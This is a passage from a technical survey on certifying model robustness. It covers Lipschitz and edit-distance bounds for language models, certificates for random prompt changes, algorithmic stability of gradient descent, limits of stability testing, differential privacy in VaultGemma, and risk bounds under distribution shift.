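A Lipschitz bound on a language model usually applies to changes in the token embeddings. A small region around a word's embedding may contain no other word's embedding, in which case a certificate for that region covers no other text. Replacing a word is a much larger change. In Newhouse and colleagues' model with a bound of 10, two unrelated embeddings of norm 1 are about 1.4 apart, so the bound allows the scores to change by about 14. This is only slightly tighter than the limit of 16 that holds for any input change, because the model is built so that its scores have a norm of at most 8.

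Edit distance counts how many insertions, deletions and substitutions turn one text into another. These two messages about a cold store differ by one letter:

- "The store is now cold enough for the vaccines."
- "The store is not cold enough for the vaccines."

If someone asks whether to put the vaccines in, the first message calls for "yes" and the second for "no". A certificate for one edit around either message would prove that the model gives the same answer for both, and is therefore wrong about one of them. "Keep them out, it's still far too warm in there" is dozens of edits away from the second message but calls for the same answer.

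For short texts and a single edit, an engineer can certify stability by running the classifier on every possible edited text. A message of 100 characters in an alphabet of 27 has about 5,300 of these. For two edits there are about 14 million. A Lipschitz bound in edit distance would make this search unnecessary. If each edit can reduce the margin by at most 2, a margin of 5 guarantees that two edits cannot change the classification.

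Paraphrase would be the most useful notion of closeness between sentences, since it preserves meaning by definition. But no formula generates all paraphrases of a sentence or measures how far apart two meanings are. A learned similarity score could approximate that distance, but its errors would carry over to any certificate based on it.

*A Mathematical Theory of Attention* (Vuckovic, Baratin and Tachet des Combes, 2020) uses the Wasserstein distance for attention, which allows it to compare sentences of different lengths. This distance treats each sentence as a cloud of token vectors and measures how far, on average, the vectors must move to turn one cloud into the other. If the vectors carry no information about position, the distance between "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" is zero. For attention in text generators, Castin and colleagues therefore add each token's position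 and allow movement only between tokens at the same position.

Too little sensitivity can also be a problem. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports how far token edits moved the internal states of Qwen and LLaMA-3 models for prompts of 16 to 512 tokens. For the pairs of prompts that were hardest to tell apart, the movement per edit tended to shrink as prompts grew longer, especially in the larger models. No two sampled prompts had identical states. Adding a single "not" to a long document may therefore change the internal state only slightly, even when it should reverse the answer.

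### Certificates for random changes to a prompt

Ordinary users' prompts contain typos and odd formatting, and nobody chooses these to do the most damage. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, derive certificates for such changes. Their simpler formula assumes that a random change adds an independent amount between $-c$ and $c$ to each of $n$ input coordinates. For one model output with Lipschitz constant $\gamma$ and a fixed set of $m$ prompts, the output changes by less than

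$$C+c\gamma\sqrt{2n\ln(2m/\phi)}$$

on all the prompts, with probability at least $1-\phi$. The term $C$ limits the bias, which is the average shift that the random changes cause. A ReLU unit shows how bias arises. At an input of 0 it returns 0, but if noise moves the input to 1 or −1 with equal probability, the average output is 0.5.

If $\gamma$ refers to Euclidean length, this formula never gives a tighter bound than the worst case. The input moves by at most $c\sqrt n$, so the output certainly changes by at most $c\gamma\sqrt n$. This is always less than the formula's second term alone. The formula can help if $\gamma$ refers to the sum of the coordinate changes, for which the worst case is $c\gamma n$. With $n=4{,}096$, $c=0.01$, $\gamma=1$, 100 prompts and $\phi=0.05$, the second term is 2.6, compared with a worst case of 41.

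A second formula does not require a Lipschitz constant, which matters for attention. It replaces the second term with $\sqrt{Vm/\phi}$, where $V$ limits the variance of the output's change and $m$ is the number of prompts. With $V=0.25$ and $\phi=0.05$, this term is 2.2 for one prompt and 22 for 100 prompts at once. To certify a choice between two answers, the margin must exceed the sum of the limits for their two scores. Even without bias, a single prompt therefore needs a margin of about 4.5. The guarantee holds with 90% probability, because either limit can fail.

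Zhou and colleagues apply this to three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on classification tasks where the first generated token gives the answer. They draw 200 random variants of each prompt, with changes such as typos, invisible characters, markup and different templates. They also try to reduce the bias by subtracting a constant from a score, without retraining the whole model.

A typo can change how the text splits into tokens, so it doesn't fit well with a theory that assumes independent changes to a fixed list of coordinates. Zhou and colleagues extend the theory to dependent and unbounded changes, but using it still requires establishing limits on $C$ and $V$. Estimates from 200 variants describe only the kinds of change sampled. If users start writing in another dialect or pasting in scanned text, the limits may no longer hold. The choice of tasks also favours debiasing,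 since Zhou and colleagues kept only those where the changes had reduced accuracy by more than 1%.

### When outputs become inputs

Many systems feed their outputs back in as inputs. If each step has a Lipschitz constant $L$, an initial difference $d$ can grow to $L^k d$ after $k$ steps. Over 100 steps, a constant of 1.1 allows it to grow by a factor of about 13,800, while a constant of 0.9 shrinks it to less than a thirtieth of a thousandth of its size. If each step also adds a new error of up to $e$, the total is at most

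$$e\,(1+L+L^2+\dots+L^{k-1}).$$

After 100 steps, this is just under $10e$ for $L=0.9$, exactly $100e$ for $L=1$ and about $138{,}000e$ for $L=1.1$.

Errors accumulate in the same way across a transformer's layers. *BlockCert* (2025) uses this to bound the total error from replacing each block of a trained model with an approximation, and proves the bound in the proof checker Lean. The theorem needs a Lipschitz constant for every block. For real transformers, *BlockCert* has to assume these constants, because nobody can yet prove that all blocks have a global constant of at most 1.

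Supplying the original input again at every step can stop this growth. Pethick analyzes models that apply the same block repeatedly to an internal state $z$ before answering. With the encoded input $u$ and the block $T$, each step computes

$$z_{k+1}=\beta u+(1-\beta)\,T(z_k).$$

If $T$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ and $q=(1-\beta)L$ is below 1, each step multiplies the distance between two starting states by at most $q$. With $\beta=0.5$ and $L=1.5$, $q$ is 0.75, and 20 steps reduce a difference to at most 0.3% of its original size. Without the repeated input $u$, the difference could grow by a factor of about 3,300. Changing $u$ by $d$ moves the state by at most $\beta d/(1-q)$, which is $2d$ here. The drawback is that the process settles on a compromise between the input and the states that $T$ leaves unchanged.

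A language model generates text by choosing one token at a time and adding it to its input. If a change to the prompt shifts the scores slightly but the model still chooses the same token, the generated text doesn't change at that step. If the model chooses a different token, the next input differs by a whole token, and a certificate for small changes no longer applies. The changed prompt also stays in the context, so it can affect every later choice.

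Suppose a bound guarantees that changing the prompt shifts at most 0.1% of the probability for the next token, whatever the model has written so far. We can then pair the random choices for the two prompts so that they agree with at least 99.9% probability at every step. The two texts are then identical with a probability of at least $0.999^{1000}$, or 37%, after 1,000 tokens, and at least 0.005% after 10,000. To guarantee a 99% chance that the texts are identical after 10,000 tokens, the shift per token could be at most about one in a million.

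These figures are lower limits, so the actual texts may agree far more often. Two texts with different wording can reach the same conclusion, and a single changed word can lead a long calculation to a wrong answer. A bound on token probabilities can't distinguish these cases. For long outputs, a developer would do better to certify something less detailed than the wording, such as the final answer or whether a program passes its tests, but none of the bounds above does that.

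## Stability of the learning algorithm under changes to its training data

The bounds so far apply to a model that is already trained and limit how much its output changes when its input changes. Algorithmic stability instead limits how much the model itself changes when one training example changes. It is mainly used to bound the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data.

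### Uniform stability

A learning algorithm $A$ has uniform stability $\gamma$ if, for every two training sets $S$ and $S'$ of $n$ examples that differ in a single example, and for every test example $z$,

$$|\ell(A(S),z)-\ell(A(S'),z)|\le\gamma.$$

If the algorithm makes random choices, the losses are averages over those choices. Bousquet and Elisseeff originally defined stability by removing an example instead of replacing it. Replacing an example amounts to removing it and adding another, so the constant for replacement is at most twice the constant for removal.

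Suppose the operator of the cold store predicts the next temperature by averaging 1,000 past readings, all between 0 and 20 degrees, and the loss is the error in degrees. Replacing one reading moves the average by at most 20/1,000, or 0.02 degrees. The loss on any new reading then changes by at most 0.02, so $\gamma=0.02$.

The definition is useless for most classifiers if the loss is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for a right one. With that loss, a single changed prediction changes the loss on some example by 1. A deterministic algorithm can then have $\gamma$ below 1 only if it returns the same predictions for every training set. Theorems about classifiers therefore use a loss that changes gradually with the scores, or a randomized algorithm.

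### Why stability limits the gap

Let $z_1,\dots,z_n$ be the training examples and $z'$ a new example, all independent draws from the same distribution $D$. Let $S^{(i)}$ be the training set with $z'$ in place of $z_i$. Hardt and colleagues give a short proof that the expected gap between training error and risk is at most $\gamma$:

1. Since $z_i$ and $z'$ are independent draws from $D$, swapping their names changes no expectation. The expected loss on a training example, $\mathbb{E}\,\ell(A(S),z_i)$, therefore equals $\mathbb{E}\,\ell(A(S^{(i)}),z')$.
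2. The expected risk is $\mathbb{E}\,\ell(A(S),z')$, so the expected gap equals
$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(A(S),z')-\ell(A(S^{(i)}),z')\big].$$
3. The two models in each term come from training sets that differ in one example, so no term is larger than $\gamma$.

The swap in the first step works only if the test example comes from the training distribution. If all 1,000 winter readings are 5 degrees, the operator's model predicts 5 and has a training error of 0. On a summer reading of 15 degrees, its error is 10, which is 500 times $\gamma$. A bound for test data from another distribution needs an extra term for the difference between the two distributions.

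A small gap also doesn't mean a small error. An algorithm that ignores its data has $\gamma=0$, but its model can be wrong on every example, both in training and afterwards. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) note in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that theory of this kind can rule out overfitting but cannot guarantee that the model fits the training data.

### Gradient descent with a convex loss

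Stochastic gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks, picks one training example $z$ at a time and changes the weights $w$ a little to lower the loss on it:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\alpha_t\nabla\ell(w_t;z).$$

Hardt and colleagues proved a stability bound for this method under three assumptions about the loss as a function of the weights. The loss is convex, meaning it never rises above the line segment joining any two points on its graph. It changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance in the weights. It is also smooth, meaning its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance.

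This $L$ measures sensitivity to the weights, not to the input. Suppose a model has one weight $w$ and gives input $x$ the score $wx$. The score changes at a rate of $x$ with the weight and $w$ with the input. If $w=100$ and inputs are at most 1 in magnitude, the score changes by at most 1 per unit of weight but by 100 per unit of input. A small $L$ therefore implies nothing about certified radii.

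The proof runs the method on $S$ and $S'$ with the same random choices and tracks the distance between the two sets of weights. At each step, the two runs use the same example with probability $1-1/n$. For a convex, smooth loss and a step size of at most $2/\beta$, such a step cannot increase the distance. With probability $1/n$ the runs use the examples that differ, and the distance grows by at most $2\alpha_tL$. Adding this up over $T$ steps and multiplying by $L$ to convert distance into loss gives

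$$\gamma\le\frac{2L^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^T\alpha_t.$$

For $L=1$, 10,000 steps of size 0.01 and 50,000 training examples, the bound is 0.004. This step size requires $\beta$ to be at most 200. But 10,000 steps use at most a fifth of the examples. After ten passes over the data the bound is 0.2, and after a hundred it is 2, which is too large to constrain a loss between 0 and 1.

Penalizing large weights makes the bound independent of training time. If training adds $\tfrac{\mu}{2}\|w\|^2$ to the loss, keeps the weights within a fixed distance of zero and uses steps of at most $1/\beta$, the bound becomes $2L^2/(\mu n)$. With $\mu=0.01$ and $L$ still 1, that is again 0.004. The penalty also makes it harder to fit the data. Feldman and Vondrak (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, note that both methods reach their best expected error only when $\gamma$ is on the order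 of $1/\sqrt n$, here about 0.0045. Making $\gamma$ much smaller than that raises training error by more than it reduces the gap.

### Neural networks

A neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, so a gradient step on the same example can multiply the distance between two sets of weights by up to $1+\beta\alpha_t$, where $\beta$ is the smoothness constant of the loss and $\alpha_t$ is the step size. With $\beta=10$ and 10,000 steps of size 0.01, these factors multiply to about $10^{414}$.

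Hardt and colleagues limit this growth by letting the steps shrink at least as fast as $c/t$. They also use the fact that the two runs are identical until they first reach the example that differs, which usually takes a while. By then the steps are already small. For a loss between 0 and 1, they prove that

$$\gamma\le\frac{T^{p}\,(2cL^2)^{1-p}}{p\,(n-1)},\qquad\text{where } p=\frac{\beta c}{1+\beta c}.$$

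The bound grows with the square root of the number of steps when $\beta c=1$, and almost in proportion to the number of steps when $\beta c$ is large. For 50,000 examples, a million steps and $L=c=1$, the bound is 0.057 if $\beta=1$ but 6.7 if $\beta=10$. With $\beta=10$, lowering $c$ to 0.1 reduces the bound to 0.018, but the step sizes then add up to only 1.4 over the million steps, so the weights cannot move farther than that from where they started.

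Ma, Sui and colleagues (2026) say in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* that developers rarely use steps that shrink like $1/t$ because they make training too slow. When they trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, steps proportional to $1/\sqrt t$ gave faster training and better accuracy. They prove a generalization bound for such steps in networks where multiplying all weights by $c$ multiplies the output by a power of $c$, as in ReLU networks without offsets. In these networks, the predicted class depends only on the direction of the weight vector. In their setting the vector also shrinks during training, in a way that lets steps of order $1/\sqrt t$ change its direction as slowly as steps of order $1/t$ would.

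The theorem assumes that some labels are wrong at random and that the training loss never falls below half the lowest achievable risk. A network that fits its noisy training labels perfectly violates the second assumption. The gap between its risk and its training loss is at least half the lowest achievable risk, so no smaller bound on the gap can be true.

Stability also depends on details of the training method. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) extends the theory to momentum, which adds part of the previous step to each new one. But it cites a proof that for a similar method, Nesterov's accelerated gradient, $\gamma$ can grow at least exponentially with the number of steps even if the loss is convex.

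Stability also depends on whether the loss is smooth. *Uniform Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD on Fixed-Point Parameters* (2026) recounts a lower bound by Bassily and colleagues for convex losses with kinks. After $T$ steps of size $\eta$, gradient descent on two neighbouring training sets can end with weights about $\eta LT/n+\eta L\sqrt T$ apart. For 10,000 steps of 0.01 and $L=1$, the second term is 1, and collecting more data does not reduce it. ReLU networks also have such kinks. The same paper shows that if the weights are rounded to fixed-point numbers after each step, $\gamma$ can grow with $T^2$ during the first pass over the data, even for a smooth convex loss. Most training uses floating-point numbers, which this result does not cover.

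### Guarantees for a single training set

The proof above bounds the average gap over all training sets that the developer might have drawn. The developer has only one, and large positive and negative gaps can cancel in the average. Feldman and Vondrak compare bounds that hold for most individual training sets. With $\gamma=0.004$, 50,000 examples and a loss between 0 and 1, their formulas give these limits on the gap:

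| Bound | With 95% probability | With 99.9% probability |
|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff | 4.4 | 6.7 |
| Feldman and Vondrak, high-probability bound | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Feldman and Vondrak, from the average squared gap | 0.08 | 0.54 |
| Feldman and Vondrak, later bound | 0.61 × constant | 0.78 × constant |

Any limit above 1 is uninformative. The later bound is nearly the best possible for large $n$, but it gives no usable figure here because Feldman and Vondrak do not specify one of its constants. No bound of this kind can go much below $\gamma+1/\sqrt n$, which is 0.0085 in this case, because some algorithms have an average gap of that size. The $1/\sqrt n$ term remains even for an algorithm that ignores its data, since the training error is an average over a random sample.

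A separate test set of similar size gives a much tighter bound, about 0.01 for any learning algorithm. Stability bounds are therefore more useful for explaining why a method generalises than for certifying a particular model.

### The objection from random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang and colleagues gave training images random labels and found that standard networks could fit them. With ten equally common classes, such a network has a training error of 0% and a test error of 90%, a gap of 90 percentage points.

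This is a serious problem for uniform stability, which has to hold for every training set, whatever its labels. The theorem therefore covers random labels, so any valid $\gamma$ for that training procedure is at least 0.9. The same $\gamma$ applies when the labels are correct and the real gap is perhaps a few percentage points.

The objection applies only if the same procedure, with the same number of steps, would also fit random labels. A short run may be unable to fit them, and its $\gamma$ can then be small. Zhang and colleagues conclude that neural network training is not uniformly stable over many passes. Two of Zhang's co-authors, Hardt and Recht, write in their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) that uniform stability "ultimately cannot explain" how well large deep models generalise. They leave open whether a weaker, data-dependent notion of stability could explain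 it.

One such notion averages over training sets instead of taking the worst. The second step of the proof is an equality that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the average-stability identity. If we define stability as the average on the right-hand side of this identity, stability equals the expected gap exactly, so it is 0.9 for random labels and small for correct ones. This definition is never too pessimistic, but it only restates the quantity we want to know, so to be useful it needs an upper bound that we can compute without measuring the gap. Feldman and Vondrak credit Kuzborskij and Lampert with data-dependent bounds of this type for stochastic gradient descent on both convex and non-convex smooth losses. These bounds do not hold with high probability for individual training sets.

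Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, also object that stability often takes into account every possible value of the data, however unlikely. They instead measure how much information the trained model contains about its training set. This depends on both the algorithm and the distribution, so the measure can differ between correct and random labels. But they also describe a problem where most existing information bounds fail and uniform stability succeeds.

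Uniform stability bounds for deep networks exist under strong assumptions. Cayci (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Optimization and Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gauss–Newton in Overparameterized Models*, proves one for very wide networks whose weights stay close to their starting values. The training method uses information about the curvature of the loss, and the proof requires smooth activations, which excludes ReLU. The bound improves as the network gets wider. The random-label argument also applies here, so wherever the bound is small, the training procedure cannot be one that fits random labels.

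Ebtekar and colleagues cite both negative and positive results on whether theories of this kind apply to practical networks, and consider the question unresolved. A counting argument from their paper shows part of the difficulty. Suppose there are 10,000 possible inputs and two classes, and the training set labels 1,000 of the inputs. Then $2^{9000}$ labelling rules agree with the training set, and exactly half of these rules assign each label to any given unseen input. Whatever the model predicts, its error on unseen inputs averages 50% over these rules.

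A bound computed from only the training set and the model has the same value for every labeling rule that agrees with the training set. If the model fits its training data, the bound cannot be both small and correct for most of these rules. A uniformly stable algorithm does not contradict this, because it cannot fit most rules, so its training error on them is also high. A tight bound for a network that can fit any labels needs either more data or an assumption about which rules are likely in practice.

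### Why retraining cannot certify stability

Without a proof of stability, a developer might retrain the model on slightly different data and see how much the model changes. EASA asks for this kind of evidence in its objective on learning algorithms. *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability* (Kim and Barber, 2022) and *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?* (Luo and Barber, 2024) prove limits on what such tests can certify without assumptions about the algorithm or the data.

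Kim and Barber consider uniform stability unsuitable for statistical testing because it must hold for every possible data set. Under a weaker property, an algorithm is stable if removing one training example has probability at most $\delta$, the tolerance, of changing the prediction for a new input by more than a chosen amount.

The simplest test uses several separate data sets of $n$ examples. For each one, it trains the model with and without the last example and compares the two predictions for a new input. Suppose an algorithm counts as stable if its predictions change by a large amount at most 10% of the time, and the test makes ten comparisons. An algorithm just over that limit has a clean record, with no large change in any comparison, with probability about $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. A test that certified every clean record would therefore wrongly certify some unstable algorithms about 35%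 of the time. To reduce this to 5%, the test has to certify only about 14% of clean records, chosen at random. A perfectly stable algorithm always has a clean record, so it would also pass only 14% of the time.

Luo and Barber proved that no test does better with the same number of full-size training runs. If the test may falsely certify with probability at most $\alpha$, its chance of certifying a stable algorithm is at most

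$$\alpha\left(\frac{1-\delta^*}{1-\delta}\right)^{B/n}.$$

Here $\delta^*$ is the true probability of a large change, and $B$ is the total number of examples in all training runs, so $B/n$ is the number of full-size runs that the budget allows. With $\alpha=0.05$, $\delta=0.1$ and $\delta^*=0$, the limit is 14% for 10 runs and reaches 100% only at 29. If $\delta^*=0.05$, which is still within the tolerance, reaching 100% takes 56 runs. The simple test needs two runs for each comparison, so 29 comparisons take 58 runs, which few developers could afford for a large language model.

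Data can be an even tighter limit than computation. A developer who trains on all the available labelled data has only one data set of size $n$. If inputs and labels can take infinitely many values, Kim and Barber's bound is then $\alpha/(1-\delta)$, or 5.6%, however many times the developer retrains or resamples the same data. That is hardly better than certifying algorithms at random 5% of the time.

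An algorithm can behave perfectly until its training data contain one particular value, and then return a useless model. If that value is rare enough to be missing from the developer's data, but common enough to matter in sets of $n$ examples, a test of its stability will probably never try it. Luo and Barber show that this problem remains even when the data can take only finitely many values, unless the test can try nearly all of them. In a two-class problem the test can easily try both labels, so a shortage of labelled data no longer limits it. But a small colour picture with 3,072 values has about $10^{7398}$ possible versions, so the test still needs many more real pictures, although these can be unlabelled.

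Stability tests work better at small training sizes because the same data can be split into many separate training sets. Applying the result to the full training size requires assuming that the algorithm doesn't become less stable as the data grow. Knowing that the algorithm returns only simple models, such as linear ones, hardly helps, because the procedure that selects them can still be arbitrarily complicated.

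Knowing how an algorithm works helps researchers prove that it is stable, as they have for nearest-neighbour methods and for linear regression with a penalty on large weights. Developers can make an algorithm whose workings they don't know more stable by averaging models trained on random subsets of the data, although each model then learns from fewer examples.

### Differential privacy as stability by design

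Differential privacy builds stability into the training procedure. Its purpose is to prevent a model from revealing individual training examples. A randomised algorithm $A$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every two training sets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one example and every set $E$ of possible models,

$$P(A(S)\in E)\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(A(S')\in E)+\delta.$$

In this definition, $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. Feldman and Vondrak describe differential privacy as a form of uniform stability for randomised algorithms. If $\delta$ is zero and the loss is between 0 and 1, differential privacy gives $\gamma\le e^{\varepsilon}-1$, so $\gamma$ is at most about 0.105 when $\varepsilon=0.1$.

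The usual method for training with differential privacy computes the gradient for each example separately and shortens any that exceed a fixed maximum length. It then sums the gradients in each batch and adds random noise before updating the weights. The privacy guarantee doesn't require a convex or smooth loss or small steps, so it holds for any neural network trained this way.

*VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025) describes a one-billion-parameter language model trained this way from scratch, with $\varepsilon\le2$ and $\delta\le1.1\times10^{-10}$. The guarantee compares training with a given sequence of 1,024 tokens to training with that sequence blanked out.

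For $\varepsilon=2$, the formula $e^\varepsilon-1$ gives 6.4, so it doesn't limit the gap. Blanking out one sequence could lower the probability of some outcome from 88% to 12% without violating the guarantee. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues prove that, for data with finitely many possible values, the gap shrinks to zero as the amount of data grows, even if $\varepsilon$ stays constant. That result probably doesn't help here, because there are about $10^{5538}$ possible sequences.

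The guarantee is also weaker for text that appears more than once. The training data could include the same document up to seven times, and the VaultGemma Team counts each copy separately. For seven sequences together, $\varepsilon$ can be as high as 14, which allows probabilities to change by a factor of up to 1.2 million.

The method needs very large batches to keep the noise from drowning out the gradients. In VaultGemma's training, the noise vector in each step was about 19,000 times as long as the longest gradient allowed for one example, because it had a random component for every weight. The average batch contained 518,000 sequences, so the sum of their gradients could be up to 518,000 times as long as that limit. With a batch of 1,000, the noise would be at least 19 times as long as the sum of the gradients. Google Research's *VaultGemma* announcement also mentions that the method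 requires more computation and makes training less stable, with sudden jumps in the loss.

The resulting model does much worse than a recent non-private model of the same size:

| Benchmark | VaultGemma (1B, private) | Gemma 3 (1B) | GPT-2 (1.5B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, school science | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag, choosing a plausible continuation | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

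The VaultGemma Team reports that its model performs about as well as non-private models from about five years earlier. Privacy may not account for the whole performance gap with Gemma 3, because VaultGemma used Gemma 2's older architecture and training recipe. However, the team found no memorised text when it prompted VaultGemma with the beginnings of about a million training samples, while all the non-private Gemma models had memorised some.

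The loss is largest on general knowledge, as we would expect from stability. Suppose a fact appears in only one training sequence, and a model trained without that sequence would state it correctly 1% of the time. With $\varepsilon=2$, training on the sequence can raise this to at most 7.4%. If the fact appears in five sequences, the bound exceeds 100% and no longer limits how often the model can state the fact correctly.

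Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that VaultGemma makes more factual errors than the non-private Gemma models. They also fine-tuned GPT-J, an older six-billion-parameter model, on Wikipedia articles from after its training cutoff, asked it to write articles on the same topics, and checked the claims with another language model. For articles about AI, 37.7% of the claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 33.8% after differentially private fine-tuning with $\varepsilon=16$, 31.6% with $\varepsilon=8$, and 32.9% before any fine-tuning. The differences were smaller on science topics, with 56.1% correct after ordinary fine-tuning, about 53.5% for both private versions, and 52.1% before fine-tuning. Human raters also found more unsupported claims in the private model's articles, though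 they often disagreed with the automatic checker about which claims had support.

At $\varepsilon=8$, the guarantee allows one sequence to raise a probability by a factor of almost 3,000, so it hardly prevents a model from learning a fact that appears once in its training data. Ramesh and colleagues nevertheless found that a fact had to appear several times before a privately trained model learned it. In these experiments, the noise seems to have reduced accuracy more than the guarantee required.

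## Carrying a bound over to a shifted distribution

A global Lipschitz bound covers every input, so it still holds when inputs come from a new distribution. To derive a limit on the model's risk under that distribution, an operator also needs a measure of how far the distribution has moved and some assumptions that are not about the model.

### The Wasserstein distance and the shift inequality

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is the least average distance that probability must travel to turn one into the other:

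$$W(P,Q)=\inf_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{(X,X')\sim\pi}\,\|X-X'\|.$$

Here $\pi$ is a transport plan, a way of pairing inputs $X$ from $P$ with inputs $X'$ from $Q$. For single numbers, pairing them in sorted order gives the smallest average gap. If three old thermometer readings are 3, 5 and 6 degrees and three new ones are 4, 6 and 9, the pairs are 1, 1 and 3 degrees apart, and the distance is the average of these gaps, about 1.7 degrees.

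Suppose a function $g$ has Lipschitz constant $L$. For any transport plan,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q\,g-\mathbb{E}_P\,g=\mathbb{E}_\pi[g(X')-g(X)]\ \le\ L\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\|X-X'\|.$$

The left side is the same for every plan, so we can use the cheapest one on the right. The same argument works in the other direction, which gives

$$|\mathbb{E}_Q\,g-\mathbb{E}_P\,g|\ \le\ L\,W(P,Q).$$

No smaller limit holds for all such functions, by a theorem called Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality. In the cold store, readings shift from 6.5 degrees in winter to 7.5 in summer, a distance of 1, and the average "too warm" score rises by exactly 1.

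This limits the model's average output. To limit its risk, $g$ has to be the loss, which also depends on the correct label.

### When labels change faster than outputs

Suppose a model always returns 0. The correct label is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. All training inputs lie between −0.001 and 0, and all deployment inputs between 0 and 0.001. The labelling rule never changes, so this is a pure covariate shift. The model's Lipschitz constant is 0 and the inputs have moved by 0.001, but the error goes from 0 to 1. Narrowing both intervals makes the shift arbitrarily small, but the error still goes from 0 to 1.

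*Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) states a bound that rules this out. The bound assumes covariate shift, a model $f$ with constant $L_f$, and a loss that changes by at most $L_\ell$ per unit of change in the prediction. By Lemma 3.8, the risk can rise by at most $L_\ell L_f$ times the Wasserstein distance between the input distributions, and that distance is 0 in this example.

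The error is in one step of the proof. The expected loss at input $x$ is $g(x)=\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x),Y)\mid X=x]$, and the proof writes

$$g(x)-g(x')=\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x),Y)-\ell(f(x'),Y)\mid X=x].$$

This scores the prediction at $x'$ against the labels found at $x$. The correct expression has another part:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x'),Y)\mid X=x]-\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x'),Y)\mid X=x'].$$

The part that the proof drops compares one prediction with the labels at two different inputs, and none of the lemma's assumptions limits it. In the example, for two inputs on either side of zero, this part has size 1, while the part that the proof keeps is 0. The preprint's main theorem on shift and a later theorem on additive models both depend on this lemma.

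Gokavarapu and colleagues give an example in which a tiny shift raises the error from 0 to 1, but their example changes the labelling rule, and they remark that covariate shift would exclude it. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) had already published an example with an unchanged rule in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*. In one version, the training inputs are 0.001, 0.003 and so on up to 0.999, all with label 0. The deployment inputs are 0, 0.002 and so on up to 0.998, all with label 1. Each input moves by only 0.001. A classifier that returns 1 below some threshold and 0 above it can fit the training data perfectly, but any that does so is wrong on at least 499 of the 500 deployment inputs.

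*Rethinking the Flow-Based Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026) may have the same gap. It bounds the risk along a sequence of small shifts, using a constant that depends only on the loss and the model "when the labeling function is fixed", and adds a term for changes in the labelling rule from one step to the next. But a rule that stays the same at every step can still jump between neighbouring inputs, as it does at zero in the example, so the bound appears to need an additional condition.

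### The repaired bound

The repair is to limit how fast the labels change as well. Let $y(x)$ be the correct label as a number between 0 and 1, with Lipschitz constant $L_y$, and let the loss be $|f(x)-y(x)|$. Between two inputs, the loss can change by at most the change in $f$ plus the change in $y$, so

$$R_Q(f)\ \le\ R_P(f)+(L_f+L_y)\,W(P_X,Q_X),$$

where $P_X$ and $Q_X$ are the input distributions. *Knowledgeable Language Models as Black-Box Optimizers for Personalized Medicine* (2025) proves a bound with both constants. *Discrepancy-Based Active Learning for Domain Adaptation* (2021) has a factor of $2k$, for a model and a labelling function that both have constant $k$.

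If the classes are coded 0 and 1 and inputs from different classes are always at least $r$ apart, then $L_y$ is at most $1/r$. In the cold store, the safe readings at 6.5 degrees and the unsafe ones at 7.5 are 1 degree apart, so $L_y=1$. The model returns "safe" for both, so $L_f=0$ over these readings. The bound allows the error to rise by 1, and it does rise by 1. When labels are exactly 0 or 1 and outputs are between 0 and 1, the larger of $L_f$ and $L_y$ is enough, because two inputs with the same label differ in loss only through $f$, and two with different labels are at least $r$ apart while their losses differ by at most 1.

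The gap $r$ has to separate the classes across both distributions combined, but the training data come from only one of them. In the example with labels that flip at zero, the training data contain a single class, so they are compatible with any gap, although the true gap is zero.

The same condition extends certified accuracy to a new distribution. Suppose a model has certified accuracy $c$ at radius $R$, and different classes are at least $R$ apart. In the optimal transport plan, inputs move by at most $W$ on average, so at most a share $W/R$ of them move by $R$ or more. The rest keep their true label, and those that were correctly classified and certified also keep their predicted class. Accuracy on the new distribution is therefore at least $c-W/R$. For the LipNeXt model with 22.4% certified accuracy at radius 1, a shift of $W=0.1$ leaves accuracy of at least 12.4%.

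Real classes may come close together in a few places, so *Joint Distribution Optimal Transportation for Domain Adaptation* (2017) allows exceptions. Its condition limits the probability $\phi(\lambda)$ that the labels of two paired inputs differ by more than $\lambda$ times their distance. Since a label can change by at most 1, the risk then rises by at most $(L_f+\lambda)W+\phi(\lambda)$. With $L_f=1$, $\lambda=2$, $W=0.05$ and $\phi=0.03$, this limit is 0.18. In the example with labels that flip at zero, every pair is an exception unless $\lambda$ is enormous, so the bound correctly gives no useful guarantee.

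Another option is to measure the distance between joint distributions of inputs and labels, which accounts for label changes without requiring the labels to be smooth. *Robust Conditional Conformal Prediction via Branched Normalizing Flow* (2026) does this for conformal prediction, which returns a set of answers meant to contain the correct one with a stated probability. It uses the Wasserstein distance between the joint distributions to bound how far the actual probability can depart from the stated one. But measuring that distance requires labelled data from deployment, which an operator could use to measure the error directly.

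### Estimating how far the distribution has moved

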